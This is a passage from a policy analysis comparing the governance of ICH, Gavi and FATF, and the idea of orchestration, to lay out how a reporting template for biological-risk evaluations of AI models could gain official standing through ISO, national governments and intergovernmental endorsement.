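Six founding parties, three regulators and three industry associations, largely ran ICH for its first 25 years. In October 2015 they turned it into an association under Swiss law. Like a foundation, an association is a legal person, but its members govern it. IFPMA (2015), the international drug industry federation, welcomed the change as a way to give ICH a more stable structure and bring in regulators from around the world.

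An assembly of all members now makes the decisions, but the founders have permanent places on a smaller management committee that recommends which topics to take up and which guidelines to adopt. According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, assembly members vote only when they can't reach consensus, and industry members have no vote on adopting a guideline. The founders shared the committee with the Swiss and Canadian regulators, according to the Graduate Institute (2019) in Geneva. Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018) reports that the assembly then elected five more committee members, including the Chinese regulator. That reduced the founders from six of eight seats to six of thirteen. Industry went from three seats to five, so its share stayed at about 38%.

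ICH is encouraging for those who want companies involved. MSI Integrity's study of multi-stakeholder initiatives found that companies tended to keep their autonomy. ICH addresses this by using industry's expertise in drafting while leaving the final decision to public agencies. Industry can still influence a guideline long before any vote, particularly by arguing over which topics deserve a guideline. It is also encouraging that American and Chinese regulators sit on the same committee.

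Membership widened slowly. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025) counts 25 members and 41 observers. Nigeria and South Africa became members only in November 2025, 35 years after the founding. By then, others had written most of the guidelines the two countries would be expected to apply.

### Gavi's move out of UNICEF

Gavi pays for vaccines in poorer countries. It began as a partnership with no legal existence of its own, hosted by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. A separate American charity held most of the money. When a government asked for support, the partnership's board made a recommendation and the charity's board decided whether to release the funds. WHO's *Global health partnerships* (2008) explains that running two such different bodies in parallel confused people about who was responsible and threatened to slow the work.

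The two boards began a review in November 2006. In February 2008 they approved the statutes of a single Swiss foundation, which they expected to be fully in place by January 2009. The process took a little over two years, even though Gavi was already successful and well funded.

The UN stayed involved after the move out of UNICEF, with WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank all taking seats with full rights on the new board. WHO's lawyers first had to deal with three concerns: that WHO might become liable for the foundation's spending, that it might weaken its own legal immunities by joining a private body, and that its officials might owe the foundation a duty that conflicted with their duty to WHO. The statutes protect board members from liability, leave their organisations' immunities intact, and say that no member has to take a decision that breaks their own organisation's rules. An AIxBio foundation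 that wanted a WHO official on its board could copy these clauses.

Gavi also has more official standing than an ordinary foundation. Gavi's *Governance and legal structures* lists international institution status in Switzerland and public charity status in the United States, which spares American foundations a good deal of paperwork when they donate. Swiss recognition protects the organisation but doesn't oblige anyone to follow its advice. Governments meet Gavi's conditions because they want the vaccines. An AIxBio body with a budget of a few million dollars would find Gavi's legal structure easier to copy than its influence, because it would have little to offer governments in return.

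### FATF: a separate body with an OECD payroll

FATF sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Governments founded it, so it was never private, but they did so without a treaty. The *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) says it isn't intended to create any legal rights or obligations. Members still promise to apply the standards and to let other members review how well they do it. FATF publishes the results and names countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier, which gives their governments a reason to change their laws.

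The OECD provides FATF's secretariat and houses it in Paris but does not control it. The staff take instructions from FATF's president, whom the members appoint. Members fund the secretariat through FATF's own budget, each paying an equal base fee plus an amount linked to the OECD's scale of contributions. The Global Partnership on AI gave up that kind of control when it merged with the OECD's AI programme. A hosted AIxBio body would need to settle in writing who instructs the staff, who approves the budget and whether the host can merge it with something else.

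FATF also decides by consensus, the rule that has delayed progress under the Biological Weapons Convention for years. It probably copes better partly because it chooses its members and began with governments that wanted the same thing. It also seems to apply consensus less strictly, since it suspended Russia in 2023. Starting with like-minded governments is the minilateral approach that NTI named as its fallback. By 2019, 205 jurisdictions had committed to FATF's standards, according to IFC Review's *FATF* (2019), although its members were only 36 countries and two regional organisations. Nine regional bodies help to review the other jurisdictions and can take part in FATF's work, but most of the governments FATF judges have no direct vote on the rules.

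In 2005, the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to implement the recommendations of FATF, which had been founded sixteen years earlier. FATF started as a temporary body, and its members kept renewing its mandate until 2019, when ministers made it open-ended.

### Orchestration

A UN body often can't instruct the laboratories or companies it wants to influence, but it can find and support a private organisation that already shares its aim. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) call this orchestration in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*. The UN body provides money, guidance, access or public approval. The private organisation takes part voluntarily, so the UN body can't give it orders, but can withdraw its help if it dislikes the results.

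The usual alternative is delegation, in which someone with authority hands part of it to an agent, pays for the work and can take the authority back. The European Commission's AI Office was delegating when it hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to build biological threat evaluations, because the arrangement had a contract and a budget. IBBIS came closer to orchestration when it presented its map of DNA suppliers to diplomats during a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. This was a very mild form, since states had not asked IBBIS to do anything. WHO could go further by recommending a free screening tool in its laboratory guidance.

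The two methods tend to fail differently. A capable agent under contract may do as little as it can get away with, while a volunteer may be too weak to do the job it wants to do. Abbott and colleagues describe foreign donors in postwar Kosovo who supported multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation. Both sides distrusted the groups for refusing to take sides, and more money couldn't fix that. Similarly, a UN endorsement wouldn't fix IBBIS's staff shortage unless somebody also paid to hire more people.

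Orchestration is attractive where a few states can block formal action. For example, some governments wanted to remain the only source of reports about disease outbreaks on their territory. As the internet spread, WHO helped networks outside government circulate outbreak news without first seeking a new treaty. States accepted these networks after they proved useful during the 2003 SARS epidemic, and revised international rules adopted in 2005 explicitly allowed WHO to consider unofficial reports.

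This precedent suggests a way round the Convention's consensus rule, but *WHO orchestrates?* argues that an intergovernmental body needs a central position in its field to recruit helpers. WHO had that position, but no body has it in AIxBio. The Convention, WHO, the OECD and the UN's AI panel are among several with a partial claim, and a private group could turn to whichever asked the least of it. Accountability is also a concern, because voters can at least in theory control a delegated agent through their government, but nobody they elected can command a volunteer. Abbott and colleagues reply that long chains of delegation often make this control fictitious, and that a body which has to persuade its partners is less able to act alone or go to extremes. That reply is reasonable when the volunteer only gives advice, but it gives little comfort to a company or scientist who loses access to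 something because of the volunteer's decision.

### A possible route for AIxBio

If the evaluation group run by NTI and Concordia AI writes a good reporting template for biological tests of AI models, four steps could make it official. The dates below are based on the template taking 16 months, as the Forum's managed access framework did, and on ISO using one of its normal timetables.

| Step | Possible date | Who could stop it |
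|---|---|---|
| The Forum drafts and tests the template | Late 2027 | NTI, its donors, or AI companies that refuse to try it |
| ISO adopts it as a standard | Mid-2029 to late 2030 | More than a quarter of the national votes |
| A few governments cite it | Any time after the draft | Each government, but only for itself |
| An intergovernmental body endorses it | 2032 under the Convention; possibly earlier elsewhere | Any one state under the Convention; a majority in the UN General Assembly |

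The Forum could start without permission. Testing the template would be harder, because the group's rules exclude unpublished data. A developer could avoid this problem by privately filling in the template for a model it had already tested, then telling the group only which questions were unclear or impossible to answer. One company's refusal wouldn't matter much, but if all the leading developers refused, the Forum would have a document that nobody had used, and ISO's members could fairly ask why they should spend years on it.

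The Forum would lose control of the text at ISO, because national members might remove the most demanding questions to get the required majority. The ISO process would be worthwhile mainly because it lets governments that had no part in NTI's project propose changes, and because a formal standard is easier for a regulator to cite. Another drawback is that ISO normally sells its standards, so the Forum would need permission to keep an equivalent version free. Without a free version, small laboratories might go on using an out-of-date draft.

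Governments don't have to wait for ISO, and the White House didn't on DNA screening. A government could ask for the template when it buys an AI system or funds a biological design tool. This step has no international veto, so it is the easiest way to gain some official force. But its effect depends heavily on which governments take it. Five small countries with no leading developer could cite the template without changing any company's reports, whereas an EU requirement would reach most developers that want European customers. A US requirement could do even more, although a later administration could drop it. If several governments cited different drafts, companies might also face the conflicting demands that the template was supposed to prevent.

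Endorsement by an intergovernmental body would help most with countries that haven't yet taken part. Endorsement under the Biological Weapons Convention would link the template most closely to the ban on biological weapons, but any member could block it. The General Assembly could welcome the template by majority vote, as it did when it appointed the UN's AI panel over American objections, though its resolution wouldn't be binding. FATF's example suggests that endorsement comes more easily when many governments already use a standard, because diplomats are then approving something familiar.

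IBBIS, ISO and the US government have already completed parts of this route for DNA screening. They worked partly in parallel, which saved time but left nobody responsible for keeping their texts consistent.

### Can governments undo a private group's early choices?

The main objection to this route is that the people who write the first draft may settle questions that everyone else should have had a say in. Companies build software around the draft, regulators train staff to use it, and other standards refer to it. By the time a government with different priorities joins, changing the text may be harder than accepting it. WHO's outbreak networks illustrate both the problem and the benefit, because states that might have refused at the start found a system that already worked.

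Templates for AI and biological risk involve many such choices. A template might have detailed questions about deliberate attacks and hardly any about accidents, which could matter more to a country with many poorly equipped laboratories. It might also be written for developers that control the model on their own servers, and so fit an American company better than a Chinese one that publishes its weights. Drafters could make either choice without bad intentions, simply by writing about the cases they knew.

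DNA synthesis shows how a screening threshold can spread and how long it can take to change. IBBIS's software, the ISO standard and the new American policy all use 50 base pairs or nucleotides. If experts decided that suppliers should screen shorter pieces, toolmakers would have to retest their software, and ISO and the White House would have to revise their texts separately. Early choices can be revised, as American guidance has been. In 2010 it had suppliers compare orders in stretches of 200, and the government recommended 50 only in 2023. The change was an improvement, but a thirteen-year delay would be far too long for AI.

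Abbott and colleagues argue for comparing orchestration with no governance at all, unless delegation is a realistic alternative. This argument is good where states are deadlocked, but weaker where an early private standard uses up the time and attention that governments might have given to a better one.

The older bodies suggest some protections. WADA revises its whole Code about every six years after consulting the organisations that use it, so those that join late know when they can next seek changes. For its first three decades, FATF had fixed-term mandates, and its members had to decide each time whether to renew them. ICH opened its committee to elected members, but only after 25 years. An AIxBio forum could promise at the outset to review its guidance within two years and to reserve places in that review for countries that hadn't helped write it.

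Governments also need to be careful about which edition of the guidance their laws cite. If a law names a specific edition, companies may have to follow it long after the science has moved on. If it names whatever edition is current, a private group can change the law without a legislature's approval. UNESCO's treaty takes a middle course with WADA's list of banned drugs. For AIxBio, a government could do something similar alone by giving its own regulator a fixed period to reject a new edition and keep the old one in force.
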